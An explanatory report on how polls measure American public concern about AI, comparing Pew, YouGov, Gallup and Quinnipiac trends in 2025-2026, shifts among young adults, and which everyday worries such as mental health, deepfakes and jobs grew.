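# Did catastrophic or everyday worries drive public concern about AI in 2025?

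## How polls measure worry about AI

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that ordinary people, rather than researchers or officials, report to pollsters. Pollsters have tracked it in the United States for several years. In 2025 many commentators decided that the public had turned against AI, but they disagreed about why. The answer matters for politics because people may want limits on the most powerful systems if they mainly fear that AI will get out of control, while cheaper electricity might satisfy them if they mainly resent their power bills.

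One explanation is that people who warn of catastrophe frightened the public. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has pushed this view. Its executive Chris Lehane blames "doomers" (people who expect AI to end in disaster) and negative media coverage, according to Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that doomerism had not helped, as Axios reported in *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). The rival explanation is that people reacted to everyday concerns, such as threats to their jobs, the effect of AI on their children and the cost of the data centers that run it. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, points to the electricity and water that data centers use and the pollution some of them cause, and adds that technology companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT arrived.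 Both explanations could be partly right. By September 2026, AI companies were worried both about a public that despised data centers and about insiders who warned that AI could end humanity within the decade, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI kills very many people, escapes human control or, in the most extreme case, ends humanity (extinction risk). Everyday harms are damage that people can already see or expect in their own lives, such as lost jobs, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), harm to children, weaker relationships and higher electricity bills. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. A warning's category depends on the damage it describes, but commentators often blur the two categories. When Altman complained about doomerism, for instance, he was responding to Dario Amodei,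 the head of the rival company Anthropic, who had warned of a "serious employment crisis". That warning is about jobs, so it belongs with the everyday harms.

### Four things a poll can measure

Suppose a pollster wants to know what Dana, a bookkeeper with two children, thinks about AI ending humanity. The pollster could ask in at least four ways.

The easiest way to measure worry is to ask Dana how concerned she is that AI could one day end humanity. She has not thought about it all month, but the idea is unpleasant, so she ticks "somewhat concerned". This is concern when prompted, a real reaction to an idea the pollster raised. The answer takes no effort to give, and Dana could be somewhat concerned about forty other things as well.

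The pollster could instead ask how likely it is. Dana says "not very likely", and if pressed would put it at one in twenty. There is no contradiction with her first answer, since people also worry about house fires they do not expect to have. Many pollsters measure belief more crudely, by reading out a claim and asking whether people agree. The share who accept it is stated agreement, and it hangs on small words: Dana agrees that AI *could* end humanity and disagrees that it *will*. The format has a tilt of its own, too. Less educated and less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, and for that reason Pew Research Center, in *Writing Survey Questions*, recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements. (Pew is a nonpartisan American polling organization.)

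A third approach is to ask people which issues matter most to them. When asked to name the most important problem facing the country, Dana says the cost of living, and AI would not make her top five. How much an issue matters to people compared with other issues is its salience, which can be low even when concern is high. Measures of salience depend heavily on whether the pollster offers a list of answers, because a list can prompt people to pick issues they would not have thought of themselves. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who chose from a list of five, 58% picked the economy. Among those who answered in their own words, only 35% mentioned it, and 43% named something that was not on the list. Similarly, more people will choose "artificial intelligence" from a list than will bring it up unprompted.

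Prompted and volunteered answers can differ widely even within one survey. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of American adults surveyed in June 2025 rated the risks of AI for society as high. When the researchers asked those people to write down their main reason, 17% mentioned humans' ability to control AI. That is about one adult in ten, and some of them meant that regulation would be too slow, which is a different worry from a machine takeover.

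Finally, the pollster could ask whether Dana would support a law that stops companies from building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. She would, but the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. If the pollster added "even if this delayed new medicines", she might well hesitate. Pew found a large effect of this kind in January 2003, when 68% of Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% favored it "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties".

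A thousand people who answered as Dana did would therefore produce four accurate headlines: the public fears extinction by AI, the public thinks it is unlikely, the public is thinking about other things, and the public wants superintelligence stopped. Anyone arguing that extinction warnings did or did not turn people against AI can cite the headline that supports their view.

### Why the wording has to stay the same

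To measure a rise in concern with any of those questions, pollsters have to ask it at different times in the same words, so that the answers are comparable. Pew's question about whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life is an example of such a trend question.

Suppose one firm asks in January how concerned people are about AI, and 48% say "very" or "somewhat". In December a different firm asks whether people agree that AI is a serious threat to families like theirs, and 60% agree. The change of wording could easily account for the whole 12-point difference, even if nobody changed their mind, because the Iraq wordings produced a 25-point gap within a single month.

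Even identically worded questions can get different answers, because earlier questions affect responses to later ones. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when the question came right after one about President George W. Bush, compared with 78% when it did not. Measured concern about AI causing extinction could rise similarly if the question opened the survey one year and followed ten questions about deepfakes the next. Switching from telephone to online interviews can also disrupt trends, as it did with some of Pew's.

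If two firms word their questions differently, but each repeats its own question and finds an increase in worry, the two results together are better evidence than either alone. Subtracting one firm's number from the other's doesn't measure that increase, because the difference may come from the wording.

### Who answers

Pollsters recruit people for online surveys in two main ways. For an opt-in panel, they find volunteers through advertisements, reward websites and sign-up pages. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes that the polling firm YouGov builds its samples from such a panel. For an address-based panel, researchers draw home addresses at random from a postal list that covers nearly the whole country and write to the residents, inviting them to take surveys regularly. People cannot volunteer for these panels, which include Pew's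 American Trends Panel.

Polls are more accurate when they recruit people at random. In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in panels and three panels recruited randomly by address, almost 30,000 people altogether, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reported an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the address-based ones.

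Much of the extra error seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward and say yes to nearly everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analyzed a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents that included four trap questions, to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least ten of fifteen ordinary yes-or-no questions. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that share to 1%. Careful screening therefore helps, though Mercer found no sure fix.

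Respondents who agree with every statement distort estimates of rare opinions more than estimates of common ones. Suppose 7 in every 100 respondents do this. If 60% of the sincere respondents accept a claim, the poll will show about 63% agreement, a small error. If only 3% do, the poll will show about 10%, more than three times the true figure. Something like this happened in December 2023, when an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, Pew Research Center put the same statement to its address-based panel and got 3%.

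An opt-in poll about AI is therefore reasonably reliable on broad questions put to all adults, but much less so on, say, the share of young people who think extinction is nearly certain. Courtney Kennedy, who leads work on methods at Pew Research Center, makes roughly the same distinction in its *Q&A* on the future of polling. Opt-in polls can also be better at showing change than at showing levels. If a panel's results are 4 points too high in both January and December, the error cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other. This only works if the error stays the same. If a firm tightens its screening between two polls, or gets a wave of fake respondents run by AI, its results will change for reasons unrelated to opinion.

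Low response rates can also skew address-based panels. Only 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit answered its June 2025 AI survey, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means giving more influence to answers from underrepresented groups, but the correction is imperfect. In the 2021 comparison, all three address-based panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because civic-minded people are more willing to join. The opt-in samples came much closer.

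### How big a change has to be

Even a perfect random sample will differ slightly from the true figure by chance, and the margin of error shows how large that difference is likely to be. As Pew Research Center explains in *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a margin of plus or minus 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that if the same survey were run 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows, because it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people surveyed. A sample of 625 people gives a margin of 4 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 2,500 people.

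The change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll, because both polls have random sampling error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* calculates the margin for the change by squaring the two polls' margins, adding them, and taking the square root.

$$M_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{M_1^2 + M_2^2}$$

If two polls each have a margin of plus or minus 4 points, the margin for the change between them is the square root of 16 + 16, or about 5.7 points. Chance alone could therefore explain a rise in concern about AI from 45% to 50%, but a rise to 51% would slightly exceed the margin. Adding the two margins to get 8 would be too strict, because two independent polls are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. When the margins are equal, the margin for the change is 1.41 times that of one poll, as Franklin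 (2002) shows in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*. Franklin gives the example of President Bush's approval, which fell from 36% to 32% between January and February 2007. Each poll had a margin of about 3.1 points and the change had a margin of about 4.15, so the 4-point drop was just within the margin.

Big samples make this much easier. The June 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues had a margin of 1.6 points, and two polls that size can pick up a change of about 2.3. Among adults under 30, though, the margin was 4.2 points, and the same pollster would need a change of about 5.9. A story that "young people are turning against AI" therefore needs a larger movement behind it than one about the whole country. (The formula assumes that the two polls question different people. Where a panel questions many of the same people again, their answers tend to move together, and the true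 bar is usually somewhat lower.)

A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and several small rises in a row can be good evidence of a trend even if none is significant on its own. But a pollster who tracks twenty worries about AI should expect about one of them to show a significant change by chance even if opinion hasn't moved, and news coverage will probably focus on that one.

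The formula also accounts only for chance in sampling. Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that pollsters should publish a total margin of error, which would be much wider because it would include all other sources of error, from bad wording to unrepresentative respondents. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* summarizes a study of 4,221 late-campaign election polls that put the real margin at 6 to 7 points, compared with the 3 that pollsters typically report. The formula assumes random selection, so it does not strictly apply to opt-in polls. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, lets its members publish a measure of precision for such polls only if they explain the statistical model behind it (AAPOR, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, 2026). The 5.7 points are therefore best treated as a minimum for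 an opt-in poll, where a smaller change means little on its own and even a larger one needs other evidence to support it.

### When two worries rise together

Suppose a pollster asks the same questions of good samples in January and December, and finds that the share of people concerned about AI in general and the share who fear it could end humanity both rose by more than the margin of error. These results would not show that fear of extinction drove the general concern.

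General concern about AI could also make people more afraid of extinction, rather than the reverse. Someone whose employer brings in software that does half her job may come to dislike AI, and then be readier to believe it could cause extinction when a pollster asks. Or something else could have raised both numbers. Kennedy and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and people who hear more about AI presumably hear more about both layoffs and extinction. The two rises might also have occurred among different people. For example, parents could have become more concerned about AI in general while childless people in their twenties grew more afraid of extinction. And with only two readings of each, any two measures that both rose will be perfectly correlated, whether or not they are related.

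Swapping "extinction" for "jobs" or "electricity bills" changes nothing in this argument, so the everyday explanation gets no free pass.

Researchers can do better by questioning the same people repeatedly, to see whose fear of extinction rose before their general concern did, or by checking whether opinion moved just after a particular warning or round of layoffs. The best method is an experiment in which researchers show one randomly chosen group a warning about extinction and another a warning about jobs. Because the groups were chosen at random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their answers to the warnings. The result shows only that a warning can change the answers of people who read it in a survey, not how many people saw and believed such a warning in 2025.

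## Whether public concern rose during 2025

Pollsters disagreed about whether Americans became more concerned about AI during 2025. In Pew Research Center's yearly survey, concern was no higher than in the two years before. In YouGov's polls, the share of people who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose by 13 points in seven months. Gallup concluded that attitudes had been improving until 2025 and cooled only in 2026.

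Pew has the longest record, which *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) extended to June 2026. YouGov (2025) reported the 13-point rise, and YouGov later repeated the question in *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), *Acceptability of AI Uses* (January 2026) and *AI* (start of April 2026). The Gallup trend, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), comes from a yearly survey Gallup runs with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University asked a fourth repeated question, about harm and good in daily life, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and in its 2026 poll of the same title. Gallup's *AI*, from June, and Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on tracking from April to August, also measure the level of opinion in 2025.

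The table sets out their questions about AI in general. Quotation marks enclose the pollster's exact words.

| Pollster | Question | Dates and samples | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and Park) | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally? | Yearly, randomly recruited panel. 5,023 adults on June 9–15, 2025; 3,488 on June 22–28, 2026 | More concerned: 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
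| YouGov | "Do you think that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be...?" Five answers, from very positive to very negative | Opt-in panel, about 1,100 adult citizens each time | Negative: 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr), 47% (Jun), 45% (Aug), 49% (Jan 2026), 46% (Apr 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | Yearly since 2023, U.S. adults | More harm: 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
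| Quinnipiac University | In "your day-to-day life", will AI "do more good than harm or do more harm than good"? | Random telephone samples. 1,562 adults on April 3–7, 2025; 1,397 on March 19–23, 2026 | More harm: 44% (2025), 55% (2026) |
| Gallup | Is AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", or "very different" and a threat? | U.S. adults, June 2025 | Latest advance: 49%. Threat: 49% |
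| Civiqs | Is AI generally a good or a bad thing? Is its impact on the world positive or negative? | U.S. adults, April–August 2025 | Bad: 44%. Good: 35%. Negative impact: 49%. Positive: 18% |

### Pew's jump in 2023

Pew has the best single record of public concern because it recruits its panel at random and has asked the question every year since 2021. Concern barely moved between 2021 and 2022, rose from 38% to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. 14 of the 15 points that concern gained over five years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time the public got to know ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Most of the newly concerned people seem to have previously felt equally concerned and excited. That group's share fell by 10 points in 2023, while the share who were mainly excited fell by 5.

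None of the national changes since then is large enough to mean much. Concern rose by 2 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the margin of error for that change should be about 2.5 points. The 2025 survey had a margin of 1.6 points, and the 2026 survey, which had a smaller sample, should have a margin of about 1.9.

According to Pew Research Center (2025), its panel answered entirely online until June 2024, but the 2025 survey included some telephone interviews. This slight change in method might have moved the result a little, but it seems unlikely to have hidden a rise as big as YouGov's.

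A more serious limitation is that the question asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Someone who was mildly worried in 2024 and very worried in 2025 would give the same answer both times. Pew's question could therefore miss an increase in worry among the half of the country that was already concerned. In the same survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024. Wanting more control isn't quite the same as being worried, but the increase suggests growing unease.

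### YouGov's 13-point rise

YouGov's increase from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 is too large to be chance. Both polls had margins of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the change between them is about 5.7 points, less than half the 13-point rise. The evidence for the separate steps is weaker, since the rises from December to March and from April to June were 6 points each, only just above the margin, and the 1-point change from March to April is well within it. The 5.7-point margin is also a minimum, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

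The rise stopped after June. The next three readings were 45%, 49% and 46%, and their differences from the June figure could all be due to chance. Optimism varied more. The share expecting positive effects was 35% in December and 30% in March. It rose to 36% in late April, in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), then fell to 26% in June and rose to 32% in August. With swings this large, any single poll is weak evidence of a trend.

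The bigger problem is that the apparent rise depends on starting in December 2024. YouGov had asked the same question twice in March 2024, and the answers were about as negative then as in the summer of 2025. In YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024), 47% expected negative effects on society, and in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which began the day the other poll ended, 44% did. By December 2024 the share had fallen 10 to 13 points, to 34%, nearly as much as it rose afterward.

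Americans may have become more positive about AI during 2024 and more negative again in 2025, or YouGov's change of method may have created some of the drop. In March 2024 the firm picked panelists to match a random sample drawn from a large Census Bureau survey, and weighted the results using votes in the 2020 election. By December it was using a different method to choose a representative sample, and weighting by the 2024 vote as well. The make-up of the raw samples changed a lot. The first March 2024 poll included 112 people under 30, while the slightly larger August 2025 poll included 285. Weighting is supposed to correct for such differences, but comparisons across the change are less reliable than comparisons among the polls since December 2024.

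The drop was probably at least partly real, because Bentley-Gallup also found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Pew's figures don't rule out a drop, since Pew asks only once a year and could have missed a dip between two surveys. If so, Pew and YouGov disagree less than they seem to, and much of the rise YouGov measured in 2025 was a return to an earlier level.

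Using the December 2024 poll as the baseline also makes the rise look better supported than it is. Between that poll and March 2025, YouGov found that the share of people who felt skeptical about AI rose from 36% to 44%, the share who felt overwhelmed rose from 11% to 17%, and the share who expected AI to harm their own lives rose from 22% to 28%. Every comparison starts from the same 1,110 people, so these increases are not independent evidence. If that sample was unusually friendly to AI, all of the increases would be exaggerated.

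The rise remains when December is left out. The March and April 2025 polls average 40.5% negative, and the June and August polls average 46%. Averaging two polls cuts the margin of error to about 2.8 points, so the margin for the change between the averages is about 4 points, which is smaller than the 5.5-point rise. A cautious estimate of the rise during 2025 is therefore 5 or 6 points, and the highest estimate is 13.

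YouGov, like Pew, found little change in how many people felt concerned about AI, even though more expected it to turn out badly. YouGov also gives people a list of feelings about advances in AI and lets them tick as many as they like. In December 2024, 46% ticked "concerned", compared with 47% in both March 2025 and April 2026. Over the same sixteen months, the share who ticked "excited" fell from 24% to 16%.

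Among people who used AI at least weekly, the share expecting it to have negative effects on society also rose, from 17% in March 2025 to 27% in June. Each month's group contained only about 300 to 350 people, so the change is near the limit of what chance could produce. The figures imply that negative expectations among everyone else rose from 50% to about 56%. Weekly users remained far more positive than other people, and there were slightly more of them in June, so the growth in AI use should have slightly lowered the national share with negative expectations.

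### Why the other polls give different answers

Quinnipiac University also found a large rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The published margins of error are 2.5 and 3.3 points, but only the second includes the extra uncertainty from weighting. Including it for both polls gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points for the change, well below the 11-point rise.

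Some of that rise came from people making up their minds. The share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who expected more harm than good still rose from 54% to 62%, a smaller increase than the headline figure.

Bentley-Gallup also asked about harm and good, but in 2026 only 39% chose harm, probably mainly because 52% chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac offered only harm or good. Dana, the bookkeeper from the previous section, thinks the harms slightly outweigh the benefits, so she tells Gallup that they are about equal and tells Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm. If she had leaned slightly the other way a year earlier, Quinnipiac's results would show a switch from good to harm, and Gallup's would show no change. A small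 or gradual change in opinion can therefore look dramatic in a poll without a middle answer and be missed in a poll with one. Pew's question also has a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026.

The answer options offered affect the results, even within one firm's polling. A March 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist asked whether AI's effects on society would be entirely or mostly negative, equally negative and positive, or mostly or entirely positive. YouGov (2026) reported that 47% expected negative effects and 16% expected positive ones. When the firm used its usual answer options a few weeks later, the negative figure was almost the same, at 46%, but the positive figure was nearly twice as high, at 31%.

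People also tend to be more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reported a similar gap in a Fox News poll of voters from November 2025, in which 50% called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. The 50% figure seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding, four months later, that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Opinion may have moved a little in between, but the difference more likely arose because the Fox News poll asked voters whether AI is a good thing now, while Quinnipiac asked all adults whether it will do more harm than good in future.

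The choice of baseline explains most of the remaining disagreement. Gallup's question shows a rise of 8 points since 2025 but a fall of 1 point since 2023. Gallup describes two years of improvement followed by cooling, which fits its data well, but the cooling returned attitudes to roughly where they were three years earlier.

The polls agree more on how concerned Americans were than on whether their concern was rising. In June 2025, Gallup found Americans split 49% to 49% on whether AI was a routine advance or a new kind of threat. Civiqs found that 49% thought AI was having a negative impact on the world. In October, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers found that 48.6% of adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that more adults predicted a negative than a positive impact from AI, both on society and on themselves.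 These results suggest that the public was not broadly enthusiastic about AI in 2025, but single readings cannot show that enthusiasm had recently fallen. Civiqs wrote that Americans increasingly saw AI's impact as negative, but its headline result is one figure for the whole period, so it doesn't show how large the increase was.

### Young adults turned while older people did not

Pew's national figure was flat, but there was a large change by age. The table gives the percentage of each age group that McClain and Park reported as more concerned than excited.

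| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose in every age group in 2023. Among adults under 30, it rose by 8 points between 2024 and 2025 and by another 8 between 2025 and 2026, when it passed 50% for the first time. Both rises are large enough to detect in this age group. The smallest detectable change is about 5.9 points between two surveys the size of Pew's 2025 survey, and probably 6 to 7 points for the second rise, because the 2026 sample was smaller. Concern among young adults slipped in 2024, so the rise between 2023 and 2025 was only 5 points, which would have been too small to detect by itself.

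The share of people aged 50 to 64 who were mainly concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. They had been 17 points more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned, but by 2026 they were 8 points less likely. The total hardly moved because concern rose among young adults while it fell among older people. In 2025, the rise among young adults roughly cancelled out falls of 4 and 3 points in the two oldest groups.

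The change among young adults is the best-supported sign of a turn against AI in 2025, because other pollsters found it too. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 2025 increase came while Gallup's national figure was still well below its 2023 level. YouGov's subgroups are small, but they show the same pattern. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to have negative effects on society was 36% and 29% in two polls in March 2024, 44% in August 2025 and 56% in January 2026.

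The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 has less support. Pew found a 5-point drop between 2025 and 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that negative views increased in every age group over the same period. Both results could be right because the questions differ, but it would be rash to conclude that middle-aged Americans became less concerned about AI.

Young adults also became much less enthusiastic about AI, despite being relatively familiar with it. The share of those under 30 who told Pew they were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026. In 2025 Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of adults under 30 had heard or read a lot about AI, almost twice the share among people 65 and over.

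### The United States compared with other countries

Americans were more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* asked the question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the most worried countries, which were the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea, the least worried.

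Greater awareness of AI does not seem to explain the American result. People in richer countries had generally heard more about AI. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about it, a similar share to that in the United States, but none of those three countries was among the most worried.

The interview method may explain a little of the gap. Pew interviewed people in most countries by phone or face to face. Only the United States and Australia had panels that answered largely online. Both countries are in the most worried group, and people may be franker about their fears without an interviewer. But Italians and Greeks, who answered by phone, and Brazilians, who answered in person, were about as concerned as Americans.

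Older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of the 25 countries. In the United States, 56% of people 65 and over were mainly concerned in 2025, compared with 47% of those under 30. A year later, that gap had shrunk from 9 points to 4.

The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether concern rose elsewhere in 2025. It does show that AI's capabilities alone don't fully explain public concern, since South Koreans and Americans differed in how concerned they were despite having much the same technology.

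### How much of the rise belongs to 2025

Most of the long-term rise in American concern about AI happened in 2023, when Pew's national figure jumped by 14 points. The figure has stayed at its new level since, moving by no more than 2 points in any year. Whatever made AI unpopular with half the country therefore mostly happened before 2025.

The change during 2025 was real but smaller, and it was more in what people expected of AI than in how they felt about it. Between spring and summer, the share of adults expecting AI to be bad for society grew by 5 or 6 points, or by up to 13 if December 2024 is a fair starting point. Much of this increase probably reversed a period of more favorable opinion in 2024. Adults under 30 became more negative more sharply, and their shift doesn't look like a reversal, because by 2025 they were more negative than in 2023 in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys, though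 only slightly in Pew's.

The increases that pollsters reported in 2026 are harder to date. Quinnipiac's first poll ended on April 7, 2025, just before YouGov's figure rose from 41% to 47%, so much of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise may have happened that summer. Much of Gallup's 8-point rise may have too, since Gallup has no data between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. YouGov's national figure has hardly moved since June 2025, and Pew's rose by only 2 points in the following year. The clearest change in 2026 was again among young adults. Their negative answers to YouGov rose by 12 points between August and January, and their concern in Pew's survey reached 55% in June.

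The public turn against AI that commentators described in 2025 was therefore a modest shift nationally and a large one among young people. An explanation based on the events of that year has to account for both, and for why the same events did not make people over 50 more concerned.

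## Which everyday worries grew

Worry about mental health rose more than worry about any other everyday harm that pollsters tracked between March 2025 and spring 2026. Worry about deepfakes, dependence on technology, creativity and face-to-face contact probably grew too, by about 5 points each. More Americans came to expect that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but in mid-2025 workers were no more worried about their own jobs than they had been two years earlier. The only good trend data on worries about children concerns schooling, and there is no good trend data on worries about electricity bills.

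### Worry deepened more than it spread

The most detailed evidence comes from YouGov polls that ask people whether they are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned about each of fifteen things AI might cause. YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 adults about the list in March 2025, and YouGov (2026) used the list again at the start of April 2026. YouGov's article on the June 2025 poll, in which 47% expected AI to be bad for society, gave figures for four of the fifteen worries.

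| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | Apr 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned, Mar 2025 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse mental health problems | 33% | – | 43% | 65% | 72% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 47% | – | 57% | 79% | 80% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% | 76% | 78% |
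| More powerful surveillance states | 46% | – | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| Manipulation of human behavior | 48% | – | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| More dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% | 80% | 77% |
| Political propaganda | 52% | – | 56% | 77% | 74% |
| Power concentrated in tech companies | 43% | – | 46% | 74% | 74% |
| Harmful weapons | 42% | – | 44% | 70% | 72% |
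| Stronger societal biases | 35% | – | 37% | 64% | 65% |
| Loss of privacy | 53% | – | 54% | 83% | 81% |
| Easier crime | 40% | – | 39% | 72% | 69% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | – | 45% | 77% | 76% |

Worries about dependence, creativity, deepfakes and face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points between March and June 2025. The margin of error for such a change is about 5.7 points, so none of the rises would be convincing alone. Together they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people answered all four questions and the article mentioned only worries that had risen.

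The stronger evidence for the rises is that they lasted. Averaging the June 2025 and April 2026 readings reduces the margin of error for the change since March 2025 to about 5 points. Using that average, worries about creativity and face-to-face contact each rose by 5.5 points, worry about deepfakes by 5 and worry about dependence by 4.5. These results are borderline, but the rises are probably real.

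People seem to have become more worried about almost everything YouGov asked about, so the increases for dependence, creativity, deepfakes and face-to-face contact may not reflect anything specific to those four harms. Over the thirteen months, the share of people who were very concerned rose for thirteen of the fifteen items, and the average increase across all fifteen was 4 points. The increases for the four harms were close to that average.

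The share who were at least somewhat concerned hardly changed, averaging about 76% across the fifteen items both times. Some people who had been somewhat concerned became very concerned, but few became newly concerned. Pew Research Center's question would miss this kind of change, which helps explain why its national figure stayed flat.

(The April 2026 figures are a little shakier than the March 2025 ones. YouGov showed each person a random ten of the fifteen items, so about 730 people answered each question, and the margin for a change since March 2025 is about 6 points.)

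Other polls confirm that worries about human abilities and relationships were widespread in 2025, though each poll measured them only once. In June, Kennedy and colleagues found that 53% of Americans thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% thought it would make them better. They also found that 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to make them better. The Reuters journalists Lange and Alper reported that two-thirds of respondents to an August Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions.

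Young adults were the most pessimistic on both of Pew's questions. Among people under 30, 61% expected AI to damage creative thinking and 58% expected it to damage relationships, compared with 42% and 40% of people aged 65 and over. Young adults were also the group whose general concern about AI rose most in 2025. A single survey can't show that fears about creativity and relationships caused the rise, but unlike an explanation that applies equally to every age group, they could help explain why it was largest among young adults.

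### Mental health, oversight and accuracy

In March 2025, mental health ranked last on YouGov's list of worries, with 33% of respondents very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse. By April 2026, that share had risen to 43%, well beyond the margin of error. It was also the only worry for which both the share who were very concerned and the share who were at least somewhat concerned clearly rose, the latter by 7 points.

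It is unclear when this increase happened, because YouGov's article didn't include a June figure for mental health. The period includes August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. It also includes the first three months of 2026, so most of the increase could have happened in either year.

Concern about a decline in human oversight rose by the same 10 points, from 47% to 57%. This item could reflect either everyday or catastrophic worries. One person might think of software turning down an insurance claim without anyone checking, while another might think of an AI system that nobody can switch off. Attributing the rise to either kind of worry requires guessing which one most people had in mind.

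Distrust of AI's accuracy was high and stayed roughly level. In YouGov's polls, the share who trusted AI "not much" or "not at all" to give accurate information rose from 43% in March 2025 to 50% in June, slightly more than the margin of error, but was back to 45% by April 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found almost no change over nearly the same period. In April 2025, 75% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, and in March 2026 it was 76%.

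### More Americans expected fewer jobs

Polls about jobs seem to contradict each other largely because pollsters ask about three different things: jobs nationwide, jobs in the respondent's industry, and the respondent's own job. The table separates these and includes one trend from *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) by Fathom, a group that promotes independent oversight of AI, and another from a YouGov poll for The Economist (2026).

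| Whose jobs | Pollster | Answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | Quinnipiac University | AI will probably reduce job opportunities | 56% (Apr 2025), 70% (Mar 2026) |
| The country's | Bentley-Gallup | AI will reduce U.S. jobs over 10 years | 75% (before 2025), 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
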